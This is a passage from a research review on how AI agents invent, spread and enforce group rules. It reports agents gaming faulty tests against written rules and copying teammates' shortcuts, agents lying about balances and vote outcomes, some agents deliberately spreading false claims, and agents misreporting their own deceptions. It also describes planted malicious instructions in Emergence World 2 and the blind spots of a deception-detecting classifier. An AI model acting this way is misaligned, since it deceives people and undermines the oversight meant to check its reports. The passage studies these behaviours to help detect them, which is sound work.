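Assigning roles usually gave the group more influence when the subject answered immediately. Nine of the 13 models did worse against the staged discussion than against the generic group. Xu and colleagues describe DeepSeek as the only exception, but their figures show that Llama 3.3 70B and two of the Qwen3 models were also exceptions, with smaller differences.

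In one example, the question was how many tails humans have. The generic group argued for three, and the subject still answered "none". In its summary, it noted that all the others had talked about tails in embryos, but concluded that humans have no tail. After the staged discussion, the subject answered "three". It named four of the speakers in its summary and concluded that "the collective expert testimony and embryological evidence" supported them. The summary accurately recorded who had spoken, and the subject repeated the wrong answer when it read the summary back.

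Adding agents had a mixed effect. For GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate rose from about 37% with one generic agent to about 56% with seven, then levelled off. With assigned roles, it peaked at six agents and then fell. With nine or more, the subject made fewer mistakes than it had alone. Xu and colleagues think the rate fell because a large, coordinated group looks suspicious. But they also changed the mix of roles as the group grew, and from nine agents on they added more agents that just agreed after the doubter had given in, so a less convincing script could have produced the same drop.

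For generic groups, the subject did better when it answered from a summary than immediately after the discussion, except with Llama 3.1 8B. One likely reason is that writing a summary gives the model a chance to use what it already knows, as in the first tail example. That wouldn't help with a team's rules, because a model can't know from training whether a particular company requires two approvals. With no correct memory to contradict it, an invented rule may be easier to adopt than these false facts, though the study didn't test this.

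The study also stops at adoption. The misleading agents followed instructions, and the subject never passed its false belief to anyone else.

### Defences against group pressure

Xu and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. *Cognitive anchoring* tells the agent to form its own answer first, treat other agents' statements as unverified claims, and change its mind only for a very strong reason. *Source scrutiny* tells it to look for signs of coordinated persuasion in the discussion and to treat an unnaturally perfect consensus as a warning. With GPT-4o and a generic group, anchoring reduced the short-term rate from 46% to 18%, and scrutiny reduced it to 27%. Against the staged discussion, the rate fell from 56% to 17% with anchoring and 25% with scrutiny.

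They also retrained Llama 3.1 8B. After training only on examples of resisting false claims, the model's short-term rate of accepting them in the staged discussion fell from 99.5% to 18.2%, but it also rejected good advice. When every other agent argued for the correct answer, it abandoned 38.5% of the answers it had got right alone, apparently because the others agreed with them. Adding an equal number of examples in which the group was helpful cut that figure to 1.1% and raised the rate of accepting false claims only slightly, to 21.5%.

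Anchoring depends on the agent having relevant knowledge. An agent prompted to rely on what it already knows may reject a real policy announced that morning. Source scrutiny could carry over better to rules, since an agent can notice that five colleagues are repeating one note. But honest colleagues who have all read the same mistaken file will not show signs of a conspiracy. Neither prompt includes an instruction to look for a record of the decision.

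### Planted content in Emergence World 2

Emergence AI announced a second edition of its simulated town in September 2026. This time, researchers attacked the agents during a 16-day run. According to Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway*, the researchers hid malicious instructions in content, introduced false information and exposed agents' private memories to others. None of the worlds withstood all three attacks.

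Press accounts differ on the number of worlds. Barkley reports seven, while Techno-Science and Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, report eight. Eight is more likely because two accounts agree on it and it fits Techno-Science's figures of ten agents per world and 80 in total.

In every world that received the false information, some agents acted on it or published it before checking it. They could then pass it to others as if it were true. These accounts don't report how many of the 80 agents did so or how far any one claim spread. Barkley adds that agents in one scenario accepted false information from other agents and voted to "kill" another agent. He does not say whether the false information caused the vote. If it did, this would be a case of a false claim leading to a collective decision.

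The malicious instructions outlasted the attack. Some agents recognised the danger and warned their neighbours, but sometimes kept interacting with the content. Some of the instructions ended up in the agents' memories. In one case, agents reopened a malicious address about 46 hours later, so a check right after the attack could have found nothing wrong.

All of this content came from the researchers, and none of the examples in the press is a rule that agents supposedly agreed on, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents invent norms. It does support two of the later steps, because it shows that agents pass on claims they haven't checked and that a stored item can affect behaviour almost two days later.

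An invented rule might spread less easily than an attack, because nobody designed it to be followed or keeps promoting it. It might also meet less resistance. Some agents recognised the malicious content as a trap, but a line about two approvals looks like ordinary office policy, so agents would have little reason to warn anyone.

### When a posting spreads and when it dies out

A simple calculation, with made-up numbers, shows why small differences in trust can matter. Suppose an agent posts an invented rule where *n* others will read it, each adopts it with probability *p*, and everyone who adopts it posts it once to *n* new readers. The average number of new holders per posting is

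R = n × p

With nine readers and a probability of 0.2, R is 1.8. The average number of new holders in successive rounds is 1.8, 3.2, 5.8 and 10.5, so the rule spreads. With a probability of 0.1, R is 0.9, so each round adds fewer new holders on average than the last, and the rule eventually dies out. For nine readers, the threshold between these outcomes is a probability of 1/9, or about 0.11.

Outcomes can differ widely from these averages by chance. Even with an adoption probability of 0.2, there is a 13% chance that none of the nine agents adopts the rule from the first posting, and about a 21% chance that the rule eventually dies out. At 0.1, the rule always dies out eventually, but an average of nine other agents adopt it first.

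The number of agents that read a posting matters as much as how much they trust it. If nine agents could read a posting but only 40.6% do, as within TerraLingua's communities, it has about 3.7 readers. At a probability of 0.2 per reader, R falls to 0.73 and the rule dies out. The same rule would spread if it were in a file that loads automatically at the start of every session, because all nine agents would read it.

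The model holds only if new readers never run out. In a closed group of ten, the first posting reaches everyone. If each new holder then posts to the same group, the second round adds about 2.0 holders on average instead of 3.2, and growth soon stops because no agents are left to adopt the rule. But long-running systems keep adding agents, and a permanent note can reach each new one without anyone reposting it.

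The model also treats each reader's decision as independent, but nine copies of the same language model reading the same text may well all adopt the rule or all ignore it. In the extreme case, all nine adopt it 20% of the time, and the rest of the time none do. The average number of adopters is still 1.8, but the chance that no reader adopts the rule from the first posting rises from 13% to 80%.

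Several other things could raise or lower the numbers. Readers may adopt a rule more readily after seeing it from several colleagues, as results from the generic groups in Xu and colleagues' experiment suggest. Some holders may follow the rule without mentioning it. An agent may check the rule and post a correction, or delete the original. The wording can change between copies, for example from "two approvals" to "two senior approvals". Agents may also invent the same rule independently, so it can reappear after everyone has removed it.

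## How an invented rule can become a real one

An invented rule can become partly true once enough agents and people act on it. Suppose the line about two approvals has reached all the agents at the software company, and they hold back any change that only one person has approved. Staff get used to this and start asking for a second approval before the agents do. Six months later, a developer merges an urgent fix with one approval, and a colleague sends them an annoyed message.

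The line "team policy: two approvals" combines three claims: that the team agreed to the rule, that its members follow it, and that they expect it of one another and punish breaches. All three were false when the agent wrote the line. After six months, people follow the rule and punish breaches, but the team has never agreed to it. If the manager adopts the rule tomorrow, it will be team policy only from then on.

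An agent can also enforce an invented rule before anyone follows it. If it controls merges, it can refuse every change that has only one approval, and staff will then comply even if none of them believes in the rule. Anyone who later reads the history will find months of compliance and may take it as evidence that the rule was real from the start.

### Convention and social norm

David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) concerns coordination problems, in which people want to act alike and could do so in more than one way. In the simplest version of his theory, a regularity is a convention in a group if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to conform, and everyone prefers to conform as long as the others do. This must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Driving on the right is the usual example. The definition doesn't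 specify how the regularity must begin, so a false memory could start a convention, just as a real agreement could.

The two-approval rule fits this theory poorly. A developer in a hurry would rather merge with one approval no matter what colleagues do, so there is no coordination problem. The company could still have a convention about where to ask for the second approval, since everyone gains from looking in the same channel.

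Cristina Bicchieri's theory of social norms, in *The Grammar of Society* (2005), covers rules that people are tempted to break. In her theory, people who know such a rule follow it if they believe both that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think they ought to follow it and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). The developer who waits for a second approval because everyone else does, and because colleagues would complain otherwise, is following a social norm in this sense.

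The two kinds of rule can fare differently when someone discovers that the team never agreed to them. A convention about which channel to use would probably survive, because everyone still wants to look where the others look. A rule requiring two approvals is more fragile. Colleagues may have complained about breaches only because they thought the rule was company policy. Once they learn that it wasn't, they may stop, which gives the developer less reason to wait for the second approval.

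### A tie-break by task number

In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) observed coding agents making their own rules while competing for a shared computer. Each of five agents had to rebuild a program from its executable file and documentation, usually within 25 minutes. They could run code only in one shared workspace, so they had to negotiate over who would use it next. In each round, each agent stated the place in the queue it wanted, how long it needed and how much it would bid from a budget of 1,000 credits. The agents then explained their requests, could message one another privately, and voted on the order. Their instructions made bids the main criterion, but the agents had to work out the rest, including how to handle ties.

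In one negotiation, an agent adopted the convention of ranking tied bids by task number, lowest first, because every agent could apply it without consulting the others. Another agent later applied "the board's established tie-break of ascending task ID" and noted that most of the ballots already cast agreed with it. This is close to a convention in Lewis's sense. Agents with low task numbers gain slightly from the rule, but all agents gain from not having to bargain over every tie.

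It is less clear whether the tie-break was "established". An agent in another negotiation described a bid as the highest "on the board", meaning the highest of the posted bids. If the second agent likewise used "established" to describe what had been posted, it was only reporting what the other ballots contained. If it meant that the group had adopted a standing rule, it claimed more than the published excerpts support, since they contain a proposal and some matching ballots but no vote on a rule for future rounds. Kumar and colleagues define citing a rule as reusing one that is already established, so their counts don't separate accurate citations from false ones. Some agents do question such claims, including one that rejected order of arrival as a tie-break because it had "never been established as a tiebreaker in any prior round".

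Some models made rules much more often than others. In the first task, Claude Opus 5 made rules in 19% of its negotiation rounds, Kimi K3 in 7%, two GLM models in 5% each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2%. The other three models made none. A separate count includes citing rules as well as making them and uses a different unit, so its higher figures can't be compared with these. In that count, the share rose from 33% in the first task to 73% in the third when agents could revise their bids during a negotiation, but fell from 48% to 37% when they couldn't. Kumar and colleagues suspect that agents with revisable bids found repeated bargaining burdensome and fell back on existing rules.

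GLM-5.3 agents with lasting memory returned favours in 18% of rounds and formed coalitions in 27%, while those without it did neither. The comparison did not include rule-making, so it doesn't establish whether the tie-break needed memory too. The study also leaves open whether agents would punish someone who broke their rules. It provides good evidence that agents can turn a proposal into a practice, but little evidence about whether they think others ought to follow it.

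### Conventions that nobody proposed

Agents can also form a convention without anyone suggesting one. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), 24 agents repeatedly played a naming game in random pairs. Each agent in a pair chose one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the results of its own last five games, but its prompt didn't mention a larger group. With three of the four models, all the agents were using the same letter after about 15 rounds across the group, while the fourth, Llama 2, took longer.

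The agents' behaviour in a version with two letters helps explain this. An agent running on Llama 3.1 almost always repeated its first choice if it matched its partner's (99.4% of the time) and almost always switched if it didn't (97.3%). A letter's small early successes therefore grow. The group can also end up favouring one letter even when individual agents start with no preference.

Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly a convention held by starting groups in which every agent's memory contained only one letter, then adding agents that always chose the other. The share of added agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. One group running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter without outside pressure. If the researchers wrote the starting memories, as their description suggests, most of these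 groups were maintaining a convention based on a history that never happened. That would make the experiment one of the closest parallels to an invented rule becoming real, though the agents only matched letters and never told each other that a letter was required or that the group had voted for it.

A convention may also hold only in part of a group. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran the game 432 times with 16 agents, each playing only with three fixed neighbours. Decentralised networks had short paths between any two agents, while those they call centralised had tighter clusters or longer paths. Agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash could remember their last two, five or ten games.

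Longer memory left more competing letters in use in both kinds of network. When memory grew from two games to ten, the time to settle rose from 419 rounds to 615 in decentralised networks but fell from 926 to 190 in centralised ones. Settling in centralised networks usually meant that different clusters had fixed on different letters, though with a memory of ten games, neighbours in these networks still chose the same letter in 89% of their final games.

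In a company, this could mean one team's agents all follow the two-approvals rule while another team's agents have never heard of it. If an agent on the first team asked its neighbours whether "everyone here" waits for two approvals, they would sincerely say yes.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared two explanations for the agents' choices. In the first, an agent predicts its partner's next letter from what partners have chosen before, and in the second, it repeats whatever has worked. The first fitted better at every memory length, which is consistent with Lewis's emphasis on expectations. However, the researchers inferred this only from the agents' choices and did not ask them what they expected.

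### Imitation or shared expectation

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) argue in *Behavior is Not Enough* that members of a group who all act alike may share a norm, but may also be imitating one another or calculating what benefits them. To tell these explanations apart, they had 12 agents play 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Each agent received ten tokens per round and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and the group divided it equally.

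This game gives agents a reason to break a cooperative norm. If all four contribute ten tokens, each ends the round with 16. If one keeps its tokens while the other three contribute all of theirs, that agent ends with 22 and the others with 12. After each round, the agents privately reported what contribution they considered typical and what they considered socially acceptable, following Bicchieri's two kinds of expectation.

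Over time, group members agreed more about both the typical and the acceptable contribution, but agreement about the typical contribution grew more. In games without discussion, where groups formed at random, the average spread of answers fell from 0.74 tokens in the early rounds to 0.32 in the late ones for the typical contribution, and from 0.84 to 0.49 for the acceptable one.

An agent that merely imitates should move towards what it thinks is typical, while one that follows a norm should also move towards what it thinks is acceptable. Muralidharan and colleagues found both effects. For every token by which an agent's contribution fell short of what it called acceptable, its next contribution rose by about 0.21 tokens, compared with 0.17 for the typical amount. Their conclusion that the acceptable amount had the stronger effect is uncertain, because their appendix gives 0.18 for the acceptable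 amount and 0.19 for the typical amount in what it describes as the same analysis. The typical amount also had the slightly larger effect in a further check that allowed for the agent's current contribution. Mistral 7B moved mostly towards what it called acceptable, while Llama 3.1 8B moved more towards what it called typical, which is closer to imitation.

The question about acceptable contributions also differs from Bicchieri's idea of a normative expectation, because it measured the agent's own view rather than its belief about what others think. An agent could call a contribution of eight tokens acceptable while believing that nobody else cared.

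Asking the questions also changed the agents' behaviour. The software put each agent's answers into its next prompt, and this step raised contributions on all four models, by between 0.6 and 1.4 tokens. That complicates the measurement, but it is informative about memory, because an agent that writes down what people expect and reads it again next time is doing much the same as an agent with a stored rule. All four models were small or fairly old, and the expectations came from actual play, so they were not invented norms.

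### When practice overrides a written rule

Practice can also lead agents to ignore a real rule. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but agents could still do so. They could also submit correct code or report the fault. Many worked in teams with a shared record of teammates' submitted code, labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

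When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams, 94% broke it after seeing a teammate's shortcut accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. The written rule was the same throughout. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted shortcut.

When the record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Some agents explained their choice by writing that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". But a faulty automatic check had passed the code, and the team had never accepted the approach. If an agent saved its reasoning as "the team allows shortcuts on faulty tests", that would be a confabulated norm based on a real record.

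Approval can't be the whole explanation, because many agents copied shortcuts that they knew had failed review. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 shortcuts, yet 59 of 172 agents used a shortcut after seeing it in the record. Vaid suggests that agents may also have copied shortcuts because the record gave them code that passed a test no honest solution could pass. An agent that copies for this reason has learned a technique, and may have no view about what its team permits.

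Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, made copying code impossible by giving each agent in a team a different task. After every agent had run its tests, a scripted teammate posted that it had written the expected answer into its code and that "everyone does it with these broken suites". The cheating rate was 66.2% in these teams, only slightly higher than the 62.9% in teams whose scripted teammate stayed silent. But among the agents that cheated, the share that called cheating normal was 13.7%, compared with 3.4% in the silent teams, and they often described it as the team's norm. This is direct evidence of agents claiming a group norm based on one teammate's statement. The experiment ended with the task, so it doesn't show whether an agent would save such a claim and rely on it later.

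Notes had surprisingly little effect on the agents' own conduct in new work. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted shortcut earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figure was 39%. Those notes may not have contained anything a reader would take as a rule, and a note that stated one might have had more effect.

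The shortcut spread between agents. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheat in each network, and let agents see the code of six neighbours. No submission had an "accepted" label. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. No agent cheated on the second problem. The cheating was hardly a norm, since it stopped when the task changed. Vaid also planted the first shortcut in most of the experiments, and never measured whether agents expected one another to cheat or disapproved of those who didn't.

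### How design can create the result

In experiments like these, apparent group behaviour can come mostly from how researchers set up the experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour and finds that 91.1% broke at least one of six standards. The two standards that matter most for norms are "minimal control", which requires that the prompt doesn't push agents towards the expected result, and "unawareness", which requires that agents can't work out what the experiment is testing. Among studies of how norms, institutions and culture emerge that gave enough information to judge, 60% met the minimal control standard and only 40% met the unawareness standard.

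A prompt can substantially change a simulation's results. One study found that agents came to believe fake news in a pattern resembling human confirmation bias, but its prompt told them to display that bias. When a reproduction removed the instruction, the share of believers fell from 56% to 33%. In a simulation of friendships and rivalries, the share of balanced relationships, in which friends have the same enemies, similarly fell from 61% to 34% when agents had to infer from conversation who was friends with whom.

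Similar problems affect some of the experiments on norms. Agents in the public goods game read in their prompt that they might adjust to "what seems to be expected in the group", which encourages them to behave as if there were a norm. The naming games rewarded agents for matching, and language models often recognise coordination games as experiments. In the contest over the shared computer, GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned that graders were testing it, but only after its deadline had passed.

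The critique also has limits. It mainly concerns studies that use agents to draw conclusions about people, whereas Ashery and colleagues study the agents themselves. *The PIMMUR Principles* reproduced five experiments. None was a naming game, and one, on how social networks grow, kept its original pattern under the stricter design. Language models made the paper's judgements about control and awareness, and they agreed only moderately with human reviewers on control. The naming games are still good evidence that agents can sustain a convention when they have a reason to coordinate. It is much less certain how often they would do so in ordinary work, where they earn no points for matching.

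### Does use make a rule valid?

Suppose the manager discovers that the team never adopted the two-approval rule that everyone has followed for six months. One could argue that use has made the rule valid, whatever its origin. Lewis and Bicchieri both explain unwritten rules without requiring that anyone enacted them, and most teams depend on habits that nobody voted for. People may also rely on the rule. A reviewer who expects a second person to check the same change may read it less carefully, so dropping the rule suddenly could let mistakes through.

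The opposing view is that a rule has authority only if someone entitled to make it did so. Its defenders can accept that the practice exists and still deny that it binds anyone, because a theory of when a norm exists doesn't settle who has the right to impose one. The copied shortcuts support this view. In some of Vaid's teams almost every agent broke the written rule, but it remained in force because the agents had no power to change the terms of their task. Kumar and colleagues raise a related concern about agents that make commitments their principals, the people they work for, never approved. When two agents agree to favour each other in the queue, they disadvantage the people the remaining agents work for.

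Both views are too strong as general rules, and the better answer depends on what the rule does and whom it burdens. A tie-break by task number fills a gap the operators left and affects only the order of equal bids, so use is enough to justify it. Requiring two approvals delays releases and takes up reviewers' time. If the company lets teams develop such practices, six months of use could make this rule legitimate, provided staff followed it willingly and not because an agent blocked every merge without two approvals.

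The false history can do harm even when the practice is good. Staff who believe the team voted to require two approvals may think they need another vote to remove the requirement, and may hesitate to criticise what they think was a joint decision. If they knew it was only a habit, they could drop it after a short conversation, or decide to keep it.

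## How to tell whether a remembered rule was ever agreed

The manager at the software company can't tell from the agents' notes whether the team adopted the two-approval rule, because a real decision and an invented one can result in the same note. Six months of compliance don't settle the question either. The manager has to find the original decision or establish that nobody made one.

Nobody seems to have published a procedure for checking whether a group ever agreed to a remembered rule. The one below borrows from two 2026 studies, one on memories of arrangements between a user and an assistant and the other on memories of long conversations.

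### Five possible verdicts

1. Extract each claim that a rule binds the group. Note the source it gives, its date and its scope, meaning the people and situations it covers. If the entry has no source or date, leave the field blank.
2. Look up the enactment record. Search for the rule's subject as well as its exact words, and look for later changes or a repeal.
3. Return one of five verdicts: *enacted*, *proposed only*, *rejected*, *practised without enactment* or *no record*.

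One entry often contains several claims. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, break each memory into the claims that must all be true for it to be true. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" counts as supported only if the evidence supports the move, the job and the link between them. "In March the team voted that all changes need two approvals" can be split the same way. If the March vote covered only changes to the payment code, the verdict is "enacted" for that code and "no record" for everything else.

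Liu and Zhao also describe a fictional user who hoped to set up a sports academy. The software stored that she was actively building one. An agent makes much the same mistake when it remembers a proposal as a rule.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell an agreed arrangement from one that was only proposed. In the test conversations, an assistant proposed a standing arrangement, such as turning down sales pitches without asking. The user accepted in one version and moved on in the other. When a pitch arrived weeks later, the assistant should have declined it in the first version and asked the user in the second. Four models with access to the full conversation got both versions right in only 3 to 14% of pairs.

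Chen and colleagues also examined what two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored. When the agents kept a proposal that the user had never acknowledged, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86 to 100% of the time. This is the closest thing yet to a controlled test of how an agent comes to remember a proposal as a decision, but it does not cover group rules or proposals that someone had explicitly rejected.

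It is therefore better to look up what people agreed than to rely on an agent's own view of it. Chen and colleagues' remedy includes a ledger that lists each arrangement, who proposed it, whether the other party accepted it, its scope and the passage of dialogue that proves it. A team could use the same fields for its rules and add the vote count. Acceptance can be hard to classify when nobody votes. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, users accepted 41.3% of the assistant's proposals only implicitly and did not take up another 24.3%.

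### A vote among ten agents

Suppose the company's ten agents vote on rules under the first article of Emergence World's constitution, which sets a 70% threshold. A proposal needs seven votes, including the proposer's, and fails once four agents vote against it.

An agent's notes contain the line "we voted to require two approvals". The verdict depends on what the records contain:

| What the records contain | Votes in favour | Verdict |
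|---|---|---|
| The proposer and six others voted for it, three against | 7 of 10 | Enacted |
| The proposer and four others voted for it, two against, and three have yet to vote | 5 of 10, and up to 8 possible | Proposed only |
| The proposer and five others voted for it, four against | 6 of 10 | Rejected |
| No proposal, but every change in the past six months had two approvals | None | Practised without enactment |
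| No proposal and no such practice | None | No record |

In the third row, an agent could truthfully write that most of the group voted for two approvals, and a later summary could easily shorten this to "the group voted for two approvals".

### The same vote after seven deaths

Suppose the rule passed, seven of the ten agents later died, and all three survivors voted to repeal it. If the threshold still counts all ten agents, the repeal needs seven votes, so the verdict on "we dropped the two-approval rule" is "rejected". The survivors can't change the threshold either, because that also takes seven votes.

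Other ways of counting give different answers:

| Who counts towards the 70% | Votes needed | What the survivors can do |
|---|---|---|
| All ten original agents | 7 | Pass nothing |
| The three living agents | 3 | Pass a rule if all three agree, since two of three is only 67% |
| Only those at the town hall, when two are there | 2 | Pass a rule without the third agent |

On the last reading, an agent alone at the town hall could pass a rule by itself.

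This problem could have arisen in Emergence World, where the Mixed world ended with three survivors. Akkil and colleagues do not specify whether dead agents still count toward the number of votes required. The town hall marked the survivors' welcome protocol for Lux as implemented. If only the three survivors voted on it, the town hall can't have required seven votes. Anyone checking such a rule needs the votes, a list of who was alive and eligible on the day of the vote, and the threshold that applied that day.

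### When the search finds nothing

If a search finds no record of an agreement, the agent may have invented the rule or the search may have missed the evidence. To measure how often a narrow search misleads, Liu and Zhao checked 400 memories that software had written from long conversations against the passages the software had cited as sources. Those passages were not enough to support 42.5% of the memories in one set of conversations and 51% in the other. They then included as many as 12 passages from earlier in the history, which supplied the missing support for about 60% of those memories. Roughly a fifth of all the memories were still unsupported.

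Someone who checked only the citations would have rejected more sound memories than unsound ones. Liu and Zhao mark a case as unresolved if their search may have been too limited to find the evidence. They also exclude anything said after the software wrote the memory, and they don't count another memory drawn from the same history as independent evidence. These last two precautions make sense for rules too, since ten agents' notes may all go back to one remark.

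Ding and colleagues point out that if the software did not save where an entry came from, an auditor can inspect the entry's current wording but not its history. They found only 88 works on auditing how agents use stored information.

A language model can help to find relevant passages, but it is unreliable at judging whether they support a memory. Liu and Zhao tested three models as checkers, and these accepted 59 to 90% of the unsupported memories, depending on the model and the method. They did worst when several true and related facts surrounded a false claim. In one set of constructed examples, the models accepted 65 to 88% of invalid memories, but at most 10% when the researchers replaced the related facts with irrelevant ones. A false memory that a rejected proposal was adopted would have plenty of related facts around it, including drafts, objections and votes in favour.

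Asking for a more detailed check can make a model reject valid memories. Liu and Zhao had the models confirm four additional true details before accepting a valid memory. The share that Gemma accepted fell from 93.3% to 2.6%, while Qwen's barely changed. Where a vote table exists, counting the votes with a simple program is safer than relying on any of these models.

### Emergence World's audit

Akkil and colleagues carried out the largest published check of agents' claims against a simulated town's records, though they were looking for deception in general rather than invented rules. They gave all 70,489 logged actions from the five worlds, including speech, messages, plans and diary entries, to Gemini 2.5 Flash in batches of 50. The model flagged any that involved violence, theft, arson, deception or hoarding, and the researchers used only the deception flags for this part of the study.

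They then compared all 81 flags with the ledger of credit transfers, records of agents' balances, the table of proposals and the action log. In the table of results, "precision" is the share of flags that this check confirmed.

| World | Flags | Verified | False alarms | Could not be checked | Precision, all flags | Precision, checkable flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18, plus 11 set aside | 0 | 0 | 62% | 100% of the 18 not set aside |
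| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 7 | 9 | 43% | 63% |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 31% | 62.5% |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None | None |

If every flag counts, the classifier looks considerably worse in the Gemini world (5 of 16) than in the Mixed world (12 of 28). Without the flags that nobody could check, its results are almost equal, at 5 of 8 and 12 of 19. The gap arises because the records could settle only 50% of the flags in the Gemini world, compared with 68% in the Mixed world. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents that use tools, avoids this confusion by reporting both the share of cases that reached a verdict and the rate of deception among those cases.

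The true precision could also be higher than either figure, up to 75% in the Mixed world and 81% in the Gemini world if all the uncheckable flags were correct. The boast about rewriting the ledger, for example, counts as uncheckable although no tool in the town could have rewritten it. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of how agents persuade and deceive one another, also leaves unverifiable claims out of its count and acknowledges that the resulting rate understates how often agents fabricate.

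These percentages are based on few cases, and the cases aren't independent. An agent that told the same lie to five others could produce five flags, and the 29 flags in the Claude world came from about six episodes. The published breakdown by model also has a small error, since it attributes ten of the Mixed world's 12 verified deceptions to agents running on Gemini and three to agents running on Grok, which makes 13.

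In most of the false alarms, an agent truthfully reported a theft or fire and the classifier treated the accusation as a fabrication. The classifier also mistook offers to buy votes for deception. Of the 39 verified cases, 32 were false claims of poverty, such as an agent begging for credits it already had. At most seven concerned a rule, and the announcement about Article 15 is the only published example that did.

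Akkil and colleagues also checked separately for vote buying, bribery and misinformation. They found about 25 offers to buy votes in the Grok world alone, but only two completed deals across all the worlds, and no completed bribes. They confirmed three cases of misinformation: a complaint that falsely denied a theft, the claim that a proposal had passed when the town hall had rejected it 37 hours earlier, and the claim about Lux.

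### What the classifier could have missed

Estimating how many deceptions the classifier missed requires its recall, the share of all real deceptions that it flagged, not just its precision. Its recall for deception is unknown because Akkil and colleagues did not check a sample of the roughly 70,400 actions without a deception flag. They did confirm that the classifier flagged every punch, theft and arson, but each of those actions uses a tool with an obvious name, so they are far easier to spot than a false sentence.

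Some known gaps are small. Nine batches failed, and their actions, up to 450 in all, were counted as innocent by default. The classifier may also have flagged too few actions by agents in the Gemini world, since it belongs to the same model family, but nobody has measured this.

The classifier's limited context is a more serious problem for invented rules. It read at most 300 characters of detail per action and could compare an action only with the other 49 in its batch, so a statement that a proposal has passed looks ordinary if the rejection is in another batch. The verified deception flags did not include the 37-hour claim or the one about Lux, so the classifier apparently missed two of the three false claims closest to an invented rule or member. If both count as deception, it caught at most 12 of 14 known cases in the Mixed world, and there could be many unknown cases.

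A search for invented rules should therefore start with every claim about a rule, however innocent it sounds. A program could collect each message or note that mentions an article, a vote or a policy and compare it with the table of proposals. This check would have found the Article 15 announcement without anyone judging whether Flora seemed dishonest.

### Lie or confabulation

The table of proposals proves that Article 15 was not in force, but not whether Flora knew that. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, uses a standard definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and wants the listener to accept as true. If the speaker believes a false statement, it is only inaccurate. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) similarly warns against confusing lies with hallucinations. By these definitions, many of the "verified deceptions" in Emergence World have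 been verified only as falsehoods, because intent has not been shown.

*Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests methods for detecting statements that a model believes to be false, acknowledges that it is difficult to say in general whether a model believes something. Researchers can reasonably assume that a model learned well-known facts in training, but not that it learned about a rule a team supposedly adopted last week. Anything the agent knows about that rule comes from its prompt, its notes and the results of its tool calls.

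An agent's private notes can help show whether a false announcement was a lie or a mistake. If Flora's diary recorded the article's rejection before Flora announced that it had passed, the announcement was probably a lie. If the diary already recorded the article as passed, a confabulation or an honest mistake is more likely, and the next step is to find out what that entry was based on. If the diary contained neither, the text of Flora's prompt at the time might still show which it was. The Emergence World logs include diaries and memory writes, so someone could make this comparison, but Akkil and colleagues do not report doing so.

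The order of events matters because an agent that lies in public may later save its own statement, and a later session may read it as fact, turning the lie into a false memory. Notes may also not be fully private. Agents in Emergence World have a tool for requesting one another's memories, which could give a dishonest agent a reason to keep its notes consistent with its story.

The audit's best evidence that agents knew their claims were false comes from the 11 flags that Akkil and colleagues set aside. Before publishing, agents in the Claude world wrote about their plan to spread false claims as an experiment on the other residents, and one agent called the material "the false claim" in a message to another. The other verified cases mostly lack such a message, although an agent that begs while holding credits could at least see its own balance.

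If the notes are inconclusive, researchers could give a copy of the agent the prompt that Flora had, without the audience and the goal of winning support, and ask it in several ways whether Article 15 had passed. If the copy kept answering that the article had failed, Flora probably had that information too. *The MASK Benchmark* similarly compares what a model states with a separately established belief, and checks that the model holds the belief consistently.

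Asking the agent whether it lied is less reliable. In one part of *Inter-Agent Influence*, an agent was meant to deceive another into approving something and later reported on its own conduct. When it had made a false claim, it acknowledged this in 90% of cases in one setting and 68% in another. An agent's denial that it lied therefore does not show that it was sincere.

### Repetition, disagreement and replays

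Dixit and colleagues use their Reflection Repetition Rate to count near-identical entries. Such entries can help an auditor decide what to check first, but an agent may repeat a real rule as often as a false one.

Comparing agents' notes is more useful when they disagree. If nine agents' notes require two approvals and the tenth's require one, at least one of the notes is wrong or out of date, and the dates may show which. Matching notes are weaker evidence because all ten agents may have read the same file, and Xu and colleagues found that a group can talk an agent out of a correct answer. A majority vote among memories would favour whichever rule had spread furthest.

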